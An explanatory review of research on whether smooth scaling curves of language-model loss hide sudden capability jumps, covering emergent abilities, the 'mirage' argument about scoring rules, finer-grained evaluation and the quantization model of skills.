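# Whether averaged losses hide sudden changes in what language models can do

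## What do scaling measurements average, and what counts as a jump?

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Developers train it by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to raise the probability of the piece that actually comes next. The average error of such models falls smoothly as developers increase model size, training data or computation. Researchers have also reported that some abilities, such as adding three-digit numbers, are absent in small models and present in larger models of the same family, with little gradual improvement visible in between.

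The two findings can both be true because the smooth curve is an average over many predictions, and an average can change slowly while some of its parts change suddenly. Whether this happens in real models is an empirical question, and much of the dispute depends on what people averaged and how they defined "sudden".

### From tokens to the scaling law

A token is a piece of text, such as a word, part of a word, a digit or a punctuation mark. If a model gives probability p to the token that follows, its cross-entropy loss on that token is −log₂ p, in bits. The loss is 1 bit when p is one half, about 10 bits when p is one in a thousand, and zero when p is 1. The aggregate loss L is the mean of these losses over all the tokens of a test text. Many papers give perplexity instead, which is 2 raised to the power L.

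A scaling law relates this mean to some measure of scale:

L = E + k·x^(−α)

Here x is the number of parameters, the number of training tokens or the amount of computation used in training. E is the loss that remains however large x becomes, k is a constant, and α sets how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as x grows. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured α on Pythia, a suite of models that the research group EleutherAI trained on about 300 billion tokens. For the six smallest models, they found an α of about 0.083 for the number of parameters, close to the 0.076 that Kaplan and colleagues had found in 2020. They left out the seventh and largest model, which did not fit the line.

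When α is 0.083, doubling the parameters cuts the part of the loss above E by less than 6 percent, and multiplying them by ten cuts it by 17 percent. Halving that part of the loss takes about 4,200 times as many parameters, or about 9,100 times as many if α is 0.076, so a small error in the exponent matters a great deal over a long extrapolation. Such curves still span more than seven orders of magnitude of scale, as Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) noted in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* when they contrasted them with the abilities discussed below.

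The mean loss is higher than the loss on a typical token. Michaud and colleagues recorded the loss on each of about 10 million test tokens, and values near zero were by far the most common. Those tokens add almost nothing to the mean, which comes mostly from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits.

### What goes into the average

A reported number may average over more than tokens. On a test made of questions, accuracy is an average of zeros and ones. Suites of tests then average the accuracies of many tasks. Much of the evidence about sudden abilities comes from one such suite, BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark), which has more than 200 tasks. In 2022 the best models averaged less than 20 on its scale from 0 to 100, according to *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), though OpenAI's GPT-4 later matched or beat the human score on 17 of the 23 tasks in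 a harder subset. A model could average 20 by scoring 20 on every task, or by scoring 100 on a fifth of them and 0 on the rest.

An average can still show a jump. MMLU (Massive Multi-task Language Understanding) combines 57 tests on subjects from mathematics to law, and Wei and colleagues listed the 57-topic average among the abilities that appear suddenly. The mean jumps if many parts jump together, but a jump disappears from it when the part that jumps is small or when different parts jump at different points.

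Scaling measurements can also average over training runs. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) point out that scaling plots usually show one run per model size, or at most the mean of a few. Readers can't tell from such a plot how much of its shape would reappear with a different seed.

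The natural way to check whether an average hides a jump is to split the tokens into groups and plot each group's loss. Each group contributes its mean loss times its share of the tokens to the average. If a group makes up one token in a thousand, its loss can fall by 5 bits per token, a very large improvement, and lower the average by only 0.005 bits.

"Grouped loss" can mean two things here. Michaud and colleagues train small networks on the ordinary mean loss, then report the loss separately for each subtask, which changes only the graph. A grouped training loss sums the loss within each capability group, squares each sum, and adds the squares, so the worst group counts most while the network learns. This changes the network itself, so evidence that reporting by group reveals jumps doesn't show that training by group would soften them.

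### The claim that began the dispute

The dispute takes its vocabulary from Wei and colleagues, who called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". They added that such an ability could not have been predicted by extending a scaling law from the smaller models. On a graph, performance stays near the level of random guessing up to some scale and then climbs well above that level. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, say academic papers use this definition most, and count 137 abilities in the accompanying catalogue.

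One example is a BIG-bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training computation reached 2·10²² floating-point operations, at 13 billion parameters, and then rose sharply above chance. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. These results are from an early generation of models. For the later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Berti and colleagues cite a score of 96.4 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

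According to Wei and colleagues, an ability can appear at different scales in different models. On 14 BIG-bench tasks, Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while the larger LaMDA and GPT-3 models, with 137 and 175 billion, did not. Better data or a better architecture may explain this, but nobody had tested the differences between the models separately. Two of the authors classified 210 BIG-bench tasks by hand, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that "near-random" is a subjective standard.

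The definition combines two claims that should be kept separate, that performance rises a lot over a short stretch of scale and that nobody could have predicted the rise. Here, "jump" means only a large improvement within a small part of the measured range, which someone with the right method might be able to predict.

### Sudden relative to what?

The horizontal axis of such a graph can show either training time within a single run or size across finished models. In the first case, each point is a checkpoint, a copy of the same network saved at that stage of training. In the second, each point is a separate network with its own initial weights. Reusing one seed at every size does not connect these networks because, as Zhao and colleagues note, the initial weights it produces at different sizes have no meaningful relation.

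Accuracy on a task can jump between model sizes but rise gradually during training. Xia, Artetxe and colleagues (2022), in *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales*, studied checkpoints of Meta's OPT models at six sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. They picked six BIG-bench tasks on which accuracy jumped from one finished model to another. Within the training runs, accuracy on those tasks climbed gradually, though with large fluctuations. Part of the difference may come from resolution, because each run has many checkpoints but there are only six finished models to compare. Even so, a jump across sizes does not prove that any one network learned something suddenly.

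Even among finished models, "scale" can mean the number of parameters or the amount of training computation. In most model families the two grow roughly in proportion, so it matters little which one a graph uses. The choice can matter a great deal when comparing models from different families. For example, DeepMind trained Chinchilla and Gopher with similar amounts of computation, but Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters.

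No set of trained models can show a discontinuity in the strict mathematical sense, because a continuous curve can pass through any finite number of points at different sizes, however steep it has to be between two of them. At most, the data can show that performance rose a lot between two neighbouring sizes, and that finding is stronger the closer the sizes are.

The model sizes tested were often far apart. Each GPT-3 model up to 13 billion parameters was about two to three times the size of the one before, but the next had 175 billion, more than 13 times as many. Wei and colleagues report that Gopher rose to more than 20 percent above chance on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering, at 280 billion parameters. The next smaller Gopher had only 7.1 billion. On a logarithmic axis that gap covers more than half the range of Gopher sizes, and a steady climb across it would produce the same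 two points as a sudden jump. LaMDA provides better evidence because its sizes are closer together. It has 13 sizes from 2.1 million to 137 billion parameters, and the step from 29 to 68 billion, where the arithmetic score rose sharply, covers about 8 percent of the range.

The choice of axes matters as much as the spacing. Berti and colleagues repeat well-known figures from Ganguli and colleagues (2022) for three-digit addition: 1 percent correct at 6 billion parameters, 8 percent at 13 billion and 80 percent at 175 billion. The arithmetic below gives the slopes of the two segments between these points on each combination of axes.

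| Size axis | Accuracy axis | 6 to 13 billion | 13 to 175 billion | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Linear | 6 points per doubling | 19 points per doubling | Steepens |
| Linear | Linear | 1 point per billion | 0.4 points per billion | Flattens |
| Logarithmic | Logarithmic | Times 6.5 per doubling | Times 1.8 per doubling | Flattens |
| Linear | Logarithmic | 35% per billion | 1.4% per billion | Flattens |

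Only the first combination makes the curve turn upward, so the sudden rise depends on the axes as well as the data. This combination is also the usual one, and it is a reasonable choice because developers enlarge models by multiples and readers care about the share of correct answers.

A logarithmic accuracy axis can mislead in the other direction, by making a large gain look gradual. A rise from 10 to 100 percent takes up the same height as a rise from 0.1 to 1 percent. Berti and colleagues make this objection to plots by Schaeffer and colleagues, who had argued that apparent jumps disappear under better measurement.

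### Two scores for the shape of a curve

The creators of BIG-bench tried to replace judgment by eye with numbers. Zhao and colleagues set out the two formulas. Put the models in order of size, call their scores y, and write d for each difference between neighbouring scores. Let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the highest belongs to a smaller model than the lowest. Then

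Linearity = I / √(mean of d²)

Breakthroughness = I / √(median of d²)

One huge step raises the mean of the squared steps, which lowers linearity. It hardly changes the median, so breakthroughness is high when most steps are small and one accounts for nearly all the gain. If the scores of four models rise in equal steps, both measures equal 3. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5, 10, 20 and 90 percent. The range is 85 and the median step is 10, so breakthroughness is 8.5, while linearity is about 2.1.

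Deciding what value should count as a jump is much harder. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used the same kind of ratio as an "emergence score", required more than 100. Berti and colleagues consider that too strict and suggest that values of 20 or more might qualify. Yet their own example, which they regard as a discontinuous rise, falls below 20.

Part of the trouble is the formula, which responds mainly to how flat the curve was before the rise. If the four scores were 1, 1.5, 2 and 90 percent, the graph would look much the same, but breakthroughness would rise from 8.5 to 178 because the median step would shrink to half a point. The formula also ignores how far apart the models are in size, using size only to put them in order. GPT-3's last step, a thirteenfold increase, therefore counts the same as a doubling. Adding a model that scored 55 percent between the last two in the original example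 would lower breakthroughness from 8.5 to 3.3, even though the original models had not changed.

Xia and colleagues found the linearity and breakthroughness scores insufficient for classifying tasks and checked the curves by hand before settling on 12 linear tasks and 6 breakthrough tasks. Zhao and colleagues, who trained small networks to count, found one seed with high breakthroughness and another with high linearity, using the same data and settings. A high breakthroughness score is therefore a reason to examine a task more closely, but weak evidence that the ability itself is sudden. Both formulas also take the task scores y as given, and marking the same answers by a different rule would change those scores.

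## Are sudden jumps produced by the scoring rule?

Most reported jumps come from tests that mark each answer as simply right or wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that this marking creates many of the jumps. On their account, a model's chance of getting each token right improves smoothly with size, and the scoring rule makes that improvement look sudden.

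The BIG-bench paper had already noted that accuracy on a task can jump when cross-entropy does not. Schaeffer and colleagues turned this remark into predictions and tested them. Their work received an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

### Ten tokens that must all be right

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is p^10.

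| p | Log-loss per token (bits) | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 5 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.51 | 3 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.90 |

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others. The expected number of wrong tokens falls by two as p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and by two again as p rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The share of fully correct answers rises from 0.1 to 3 percent over the first interval and from 3 to 35 percent over the second. By the time the model gets a third of its answers fully right, its log-loss per token has already fallen by 85 percent from its level at p = 0.5. Counting only exact answers therefore makes the improvement look late and abrupt.

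Multiple-choice tests can also make a change look more abrupt, because they usually give full credit when the model puts its highest probability on the right option and none otherwise. With two options, a move from 0.49 to 0.51 on the right one changes the score for that question from 0 to 1. The score for the whole test jumps only if many questions cross that threshold at about the same model size. If they cross at widely different sizes, average accuracy rises gradually, even though the score for every question changes from 0 to 1.

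Small tests make the problem worse, because a test with n questions can't measure a success rate below 1/n. At p = 0.5, a model gets about one ten-token answer in a thousand fully right, so on a 100-question test it would score exactly zero nine times out of ten and appear to lack the ability completely.

To connect p with model size, Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token follows a power law. Write N for the number of parameters, m for the number of tokens in the answer, and c and α for constants. With losses in natural logarithms,

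loss per token = (N/c)^(−α)

exact accuracy ≈ exp(−m·(N/c)^(−α))

They offer the power law as an illustration, and their argument doesn't depend on that exact form. But we can use the formula to check how much exact scoring can sharpen the rise in accuracy. On a logarithmic size axis, a longer answer (a larger m) shifts the accuracy curve to the right, by a factor of m^(1/α) in size, without making it steeper, because the steepness depends only on α.

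With an α of 0.083, the value Michaud and colleagues measured for the average loss, a tenfold increase in parameters never raises accuracy by more than 7 percentage points. Raising accuracy from 10 to 90 percent would take more than 10^16 times as many parameters. With an α of 0.85, the same rise takes 38 times as many and would look like a jump on most published graphs.

GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition rose from 1 to 8 to 80 percent across three model sizes, which implies an exponent close to the higher value. If −ln(accuracy) is taken as the loss on a whole answer, α is 0.78 between the two smaller models and 0.93 between the two larger ones, about ten times the exponent of the average loss. So exact scoring alone can't account for the rise. The loss on these answers must also have fallen much faster than the loss on ordinary text, and the average hides that difference.

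This calculation is rough because it treats accuracy as a probability, assumes every sum is equally hard, and compares GPT-3 with an exponent from another family of models.

The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues say in a footnote, and so is the assumption that every token has the same error rate. Models with the same average p can therefore have very different accuracies. If a model gets each token right with probability 0.99 on half the questions and 0.01 on the other half, its average p is 0.5, as in the top row of the table, but it gets 45 percent of the answers fully right instead of 0.1 percent.

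### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested arithmetic on the four GPT-3 and InstructGPT models then available through OpenAI's interface, which had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The researchers scored the same outputs by accuracy, which counted only exact answers as correct, and by token edit distance, which is the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the output into the right answer.

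When the answers had four or five digits, accuracy rose suddenly with model size, while edit distance improved steadily. The researchers also generated more test questions to measure low success rates, and found that every model beat chance even on exact accuracy. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected from p^m.

These results are good evidence that the smaller models had some of the ability and that ordinary tests had not detected it. They are weaker evidence that the ability improved smoothly with size, because there were only four sizes and the largest model had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest. Edit distance is also an average over the digits of an answer. If a model suddenly learned one digit of a five-digit product, the distance would fall by at most one, and gradual gains on the other digits could hide the change.

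For the wider survey, the researchers used published BIG-bench results because other companies' models were mostly private. They computed an emergence score, which uses the same formula as breakthroughness, for combinations of task, scoring rule and model family. At most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 preferred scoring rules showed possible jumps. Only 4 of the 39 appeared in a list of jumps that Wei had labelled by hand, and two of those, exact string match and the right-or-wrong multiple-choice grade, accounted for more than 92 percent of the cases.

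We would expect this concentration if the argument is right. However, a scoring rule that BIG-bench uses often will produce more curves of every kind, so the 92 percent would be more informative if compared with those two rules' share of all results. Schaeffer and colleagues also warn that some apparent jumps could occur by chance. They count at least 220 tasks, about 40 rules per task and about 10 model families, which they put at roughly a million combinations, although those numbers multiply to 88,000. With either total, noise alone would make some curves look like jumps.

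They then took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under the multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score. For a question with two outcomes, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the right one, so lower is better. The jumps disappeared under this score. This result has drawn the most specific criticism of any in the paper, about what counts as guessing on the Brier scale.

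In the last set of experiments, the researchers deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of abrupt gains. They trained small networks called autoencoders to compress photographs and rebuild them. The squared error of the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They got similar curves for networks that classify handwritten characters when they gave credit only if a network correctly classified every image in a set of up to five. With handwritten digits, the effect was stronger when they plotted fewer model sizes.

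A scoring rule can by itself make a smooth change look like a jump. That can't show which published jumps arose this way, and Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim to know. They write that nothing in their paper should be read as saying that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they accept that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to. An article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) went further, under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". The experiments don't support that claim, because they covered only a few tasks and models and did not involve any forecasting.

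### When only the exact answer will do

Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, responded in a blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. In an essay on the dispute, Niroula reports Wei's argument about the choice of metric, which is that exactness matters in tasks such as arithmetic. An answer of 390 to 250 + 130 is only one digit off, but it is still wrong. Niroula adds that most problems people care about, such as medical diagnosis and weather forecasting, depend nonlinearly on the error per token.

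Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) make much the same objection in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. They argue that a smooth substitute score doesn't explain the sudden rise in the score people want to know about.

The objection doesn't change the arithmetic of p^10. For a user who needs ten correct tokens in a row, the system does suddenly become more useful, even if the probability of each token rose slowly. The two sides disagree mainly about whether "ability" should mean the underlying probability or the finished answer. The finished answer is often what matters to people worried about what a larger model will be able to do, and a gradual rise in the underlying probability helps them only if someone measured it in time.

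Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that the mirage paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when, so in that sense the abilities remain unpredictable. To predict a jump using p^m, a forecaster would need to know p for the task in small models and how fast p grows.

Average loss on general text is a poor guide to how well models do on hard tests. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) compared 18 reasoning models on six such tests in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*. Ranking the models by their loss on general web text gave a correlation of only 0.36 with their actual ranking on the tests, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ranking them by scores based on the probabilities they assigned to tokens in worked solutions gave a correlation of 0.81.

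### A threshold that remains under continuous scores

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found a case in which jumps remained under a continuous metric, which is evidence that scoring rules don't cause all jumps. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text and saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. They tested the checkpoints on 12 datasets and plotted each score against the average training loss instead of model size.

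Models with the same loss scored about equally well, even when they differed in size. On eight datasets, scores improved steadily from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a set of Chinese exam questions), the GSM8K mathematics problems and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to rise. The researchers also trained 28 smaller models on up to 500 billion tokens each, and these stayed close to guessing on the same four datasets.

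For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues replaced accuracy with two continuous metrics, the probability of the right option and the Brier score. The probability of the right option stayed flat until near the loss where accuracy began to rise, then rose too. The Brier score improved earlier, but they argue that this early improvement had nothing to do with the questions.

Their argument depends on what a model can score without reading the question. On a four-option test, the full Brier score adds up the squared errors for all four options. A model that always gives option A a probability of 1 scores 1.5 on average, if each letter is right equally often. A model that always gives every option 25 percent scores 0.75. A model could therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less confident, without learning to answer anything. In the experiment, the Brier score did not fall below 0.75 before the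 loss reached the threshold.

Du and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the LaMDA result. Schaeffer and colleagues had shown smooth Brier curves for four tasks with two, two, four and five answer options. Guessing would score 0.25, 0.25, 0.1875 and 0.16 on these tasks if the published values are Brier scores divided by the number of options. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth curves would then mostly show smaller models approaching the level of a guess, and the real gain would still come with the last increase in model size. This criticism is plausible but not certain, because the division is inferred from the size of the published values.

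They raise a similar problem with Xia and colleagues' finding that the perplexity of the right option improves smoothly. Perplexity can fall for the right and wrong options at the same time, without the model getting better at telling them apart. A continuous score can therefore measure something other than the ability in question.

The threshold is better evidence that improvement is hard to predict than that it is sudden. Once loss falls below about 2.2, performance climbs gradually, so the curve bends but perhaps doesn't jump. Someone who had only the models with losses above the threshold would have seen no trend to extend.

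The continuous metrics also cover only two of the four datasets. The GSM8K problems require an exact final answer after several steps of reasoning, so the scoring rule could still explain the jumps there. The multiple-choice format is a less convincing explanation for MMLU and C-Eval, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues think MMLU and C-Eval are simply harder. The value of 2.2 is specific to their training text and how they split it into tokens, so it can't serve as a general warning level.

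If average loss follows a scaling law in model size, their threshold in loss corresponds to a threshold in size. A smooth curve for average loss can then hide a task on which the same models' performance stays flat over a wide range of sizes before it rises.

### Success rates too small for an ordinary test

Hu and colleagues kept the exact score but measured it much more finely. In their method, PassUntil, a model generates answers to a question until r of them are correct, where r is usually 1 or 2. If this takes K attempts, the estimated chance of success is r/K. They stop after about 100,000 attempts, so they can detect success rates near one in 100,000. A test with one attempt per question would almost always record such rates as zero.

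Researchers trained two series of models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, one on computer code and the other on code mixed with general text. Even very small models sometimes succeeded, and success rates rose steadily with size. If the success rate follows the formula exp(−cN^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters, a graph of log(−log(success rate)) against log(N) should be a straight line. The graphs were nearly straight for HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and for two BIG-bench tasks, one on dates and one on naming films from emoji. The film task had been a common example of an ability that appears suddenly.

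This supports the claim by Schaeffer and colleagues that some apparent jumps come from coarse measurement. Such smooth growth can also be slow. The exponent was 0.29 for HumanEval and between 0.1 and 0.2 for the BIG-bench tasks. At 0.29, going from 10 to 90 percent would take about 40,000 times as many parameters.

The researchers also used the smaller models to predict the success rate of the 2.4-billion-parameter model. For HumanEval in the code-only series, they predicted 5.987 percent and measured 5.990 percent. The paper's headline error of 0.05 percent comes from this prediction, which was the best of four. For the film task, they predicted 0.31 percent and measured 0.26 percent, so the forecast was about a fifth too high. The target model was also only 1.6 times the size of the largest model used for the prediction. Under the formula, accuracy rises fastest at 37 percent, so none of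 these forecasts reached the steep part of the curve.

Success on another set of tasks did not follow the simple law, even with finer measurement. Hu and colleagues tested eight BIG-bench tasks in which a model has to pick up an unusual pattern from four examples in the prompt. On five of them, success rose faster than the formula allows, and the rate of improvement increased with model size. For the other three, they lacked one or two of the data points they needed, because the smallest models failed even with 100,000 attempts. Each task had only 20 questions, so the shape of any one curve is uncertain.

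They call this pattern accelerated emergence, and they prove that it can't come from having to get several steps right. Suppose the steps are independent and each improves according to its own power law. The steps that improve quickly soon stop causing errors, and the slowest one increasingly limits the whole answer. The whole answer therefore improves more slowly than a simple power law predicts, or at best keeps pace with it. If it improves faster, either at least one step doesn't follow a simple power law or the steps aren't independent.

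As an alternative, Hu and colleagues suggest that a model contains several circuits (groups of internal components that each solve the task differently) and that a better circuit takes over as the model grows. A curve based on two circuits fits the data more closely, but it also has more adjustable constants. Hu and colleagues describe their check of this explanation as superficial.

PassUntil works only where random guessing almost never succeeds. On a four-option test, random guessing is right a quarter of the time, and more attempts would only measure that rate more precisely. The method therefore can't show what happens on MMLU before the threshold Du and colleagues found.

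### Jumps inside a smooth score

The mirage argument assumes that loss falls smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues justify this by pointing to scaling laws, but those laws describe an average over a large body of text, and the loss on a small group of tokens, such as the digits of a sum, may not follow the same curve. The argument shows that exact scoring can make a smooth change look sudden, but not that the change on a particular task was smooth.

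Plotting a continuous metric for the task helps, but the plot usually shows another average. If the probability of a correct answer jumps from 1 to 99 percent on each of 100 test questions, but at model sizes spread evenly along the axis, the average probability rises in an almost straight line and the average Brier score improves steadily. Changing the scoring rule would not reveal the jumps in these averages.

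Performance on different real questions can move in opposite directions as models scale. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) sorted questions by difficulty and found that performance on hard ones first fell with scale and later recovered, while performance on easy ones first rose. The two trends offset each other, so the overall score stayed flat before it climbed.

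Switching to a continuous metric is therefore more informative when the average still jumps than when it is smooth. If it jumps, many questions must have improved at about the same point, and the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation. Zhao and colleagues report jumps of this kind in some of their training runs. If the average is smooth, the individual questions may have improved smoothly or may have jumped at different points. Schaeffer and colleagues leave the second possibility open. They call the proposal by Michaud and colleagues that models acquire skills in discrete units "a very interesting hypothesis" that deserves more study, but none of their experiments tests it.

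## How can many sudden jumps add up to a smooth curve?

The hypothesis that Schaeffer and colleagues left untested would also explain why average loss follows a power law. Michaud and colleagues suppose that a language model learns many separate skills and facts, each of which it either has or lacks at any moment. They call each one a quantum, after the packets of energy Max Planck proposed in 1900. Continuing a numbered list might be one quantum, and recalling a particular date another. The average loss drops each time the model learns a quantum, but nearly all of these drops are too small to see.

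### From separate skills to a power law

Michaud and colleagues make three assumptions. Learning a quantum lowers the loss on the tokens that depend on it from b to a, with no stage in between. Networks learn the most useful quanta first. And the share of tokens that use a quantum falls as a power law down the list, so that for the quantum in place k the share is

p_k = k^(−(α+1)) / ζ(α+1)

Here ζ(α+1) is the sum of k^(−(α+1)) over k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and dividing by it makes the shares add up to 1. Word frequencies roughly follow this kind of law.

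Two simplifications make the average easy to work out. Every token is monogenic, which means that predicting it depends on a single quantum, and a and b are the same for all quanta. Once the network has learned the first n quanta, its loss is a on the tokens that use them and b on all the others:

L_n = a + (b − a)·(p_(n+1) + p_(n+2) + …)

The sum in brackets is the share of tokens whose quantum the network still lacks. Replacing the sum with an integral gives

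L_n ≈ a + K·n^(−α), where K = (b − a) / (α·ζ(α+1))

This has the form of a scaling law, where *a* is the loss that remains at any scale and the number of quanta measures scale.

Michaud and colleagues connect n with model size by assuming that every quantum takes up the same number of parameters. Then n is proportional to the number of parameters, and the exponent for model size is α. For data, they assume that a network learns a quantum only after training on some fixed number of tokens that use it. A training set of D tokens contains about D·p_k tokens that use quantum k, so n grows only as D^(1/(α+1)), and the exponent for data is α/(α+1). A similar argument gives the same exponent for training time.

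The result doesn't depend much on a and b being constant. If rare quanta start from a higher loss than common ones, as they would if the network at first predicted each token from its overall frequency, the curve is a power law with a slowly changing logarithmic correction.

Suppose α is 0.4 and each quantum lowers the loss by 1 bit on the tokens that use it. The formulas then give these drops in the average loss.

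| Quantum | Drop in the average (bits) | Loss above a just before (bits) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.32 | 1.00 | 32% |
| 10th | 0.013 | 0.33 | 4% |
| 100th | 0.0005 | 0.128 | 0.4% |
| 1,000th | 0.00002 | 0.051 | 0.04% |

The relative drop is very close to α/k except at the very top of the list. The 100th quantum still lowers the loss by a full bit on the tokens that use it, but those are only about one token in 2,000.

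Smaller exponents make the jumps even harder to see. Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 on the Pythia models. At that value, the most useful quantum would remove only 8 percent of the loss above a. A network would need about 2,400 quanta to remove half of that loss and about 10 million to remove three quarters of it.

### When a jump would still show

A jump shows in the average if the quantum is near the top of the list, as in the first row of the table. Further down, it shows only if the network learns many quanta at nearly the same time. With α = 0.4, a network that already had 100 quanta would need to learn about 30 more at once to reduce the remaining loss by 10 percent.

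If one model has 100 quanta and the next has 200, the larger model's loss above a is 24 percent lower. That difference consists of 100 separate drops of 0.2 to 0.4 percent each, and a graph with one point per model can't show any of them.

A test of one narrow ability can show a jump much more clearly, because a quantum that matters for one token in 2,000 of ordinary text may matter for every question on the test. According to Michaud and colleagues, performance on a task should improve suddenly if it depends on one quantum, or on several close together in the list, and gradually if it depends on quanta spread widely across the list.

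The average can look smooth even if the frequencies don't follow a power law, but the power law gives the curve its particular shape.

### Networks trained on parity problems

To check that a network could behave this way, Michaud and colleagues built a dataset to fit the theory. Each example had 100 random bits and a label naming one of 500 subtasks. For each subtask, the researchers picked three of the 100 positions, and the network had to output whether the number of ones in those positions was odd or even. This parity problem suits the theory because a network that uses only two of the three bits can do no better than guess, so its loss is 1 bit.

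The subtask frequencies followed the power law with α = 0.4. The most common subtask made up about a third of the examples and the rarest about one in 17,000. The researchers trained small networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons, and varied the number of training examples from 10,000 to 5 million.

On each subtask, the loss stayed flat for a while and then fell sharply. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss fell smoothly, close to a power law. So a smooth scaling curve can be the average of many losses that each fall suddenly. The experiment can't show whether ordinary text has the same structure, because the researchers built in both the separate subtasks and their frequencies.

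Even with data constructed for the experiment, some exponents did not match the theory. The predicted exponent for training time was 0.29, but the measured one was about 0.45. The theory assumes that a subtask half as common takes twice as long to learn, but in the experiment it took only about 1.75 times as long, so the average loss fell faster than expected. Results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the initial weights influenced which subtasks a small network learned.

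### How training could produce sudden learning

Michaud and colleagues assume that networks learn each quantum suddenly. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) show in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* how ordinary training could cause this. In their model, the strength of each skill is the product of two adjustable numbers, which imitates a two-layer network. Training has to raise this product to a target value S.

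When both numbers are tiny, changing either one barely affects the product, so progress is slow. As one grows, changes to the other have more effect, and progress speeds up until the product nears its target. If R_k is the strength of skill k, T the training time and η the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, then

R_k/S = 1 / (1 + (S/R_k(0) − 1)·e^(−2η·p_k·S·T))

This curve is S-shaped. If the initial strength R_k(0) is very small, the curve stays flat for a long time before it rises. Training time appears in the formula only as p_k·T, so a skill that is half as common follows the same curve at half the speed.

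At the 100th skill, with α at 0.4, the network needs about 1.4 percent more training to learn the next skill, and learning it lowers the remaining loss by 0.4 percent. The ratio of the two, 0.29, is the exponent for training time. It equals α/(α+1), as Michaud and colleagues predicted.

Nam and colleagues then tried to predict when a real two-layer network would learn each of five parity tasks. They fitted one constant each for training time, amount of data and network size, using a network that was learning a single task. The fits implied that the network needed about 800 examples and four hidden neurons per task. With these constants, the formulas predicted fairly well when the network would begin to improve on each of the five tasks.

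Nam and colleagues predicted less accurately how long the improvement would take. The network was slower to finish learning each task than the S-curve predicts, because several neurons contributed to the answer and learned at different speeds. Even on a problem with no partial credit, the change inside the network was more gradual than a single step. They also trained a transformer, the type of network used for language models, on the parity tasks. The time at which it began to learn task k grew as k^(α+1), as in their formula.

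### How far averaging can stretch a jump

Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) measured the smoothing in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*. They trained a network on 64 parity tasks of two bits each, with the frequency of task k proportional to 1/k. The loss on individual tasks collapsed quickly and at different times. The fall in the average loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median task.

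That figure comes from one training run, and it depends heavily on the experiment's design. The most common task was 64 times as frequent as the rarest, which spread the learning times widely. If frequency alone set the learning time, 64 equally common tasks would all have improved at the same time, and the average would have jumped too.

But frequency does not completely determine the order of learning. The correlation between a task's frequency and its learning time was −0.80 in the main run, and between −0.63 and −0.77 when the researchers changed the seed or reassigned the frequencies. The order can also depend on whether one task builds on another. When the researchers gave the network the composite tasks about as often as the simpler tasks they were built from, it always learned the simpler task first. When the composite tasks came up five times as often, it learned the composite task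 first in 73 of 96 cases.

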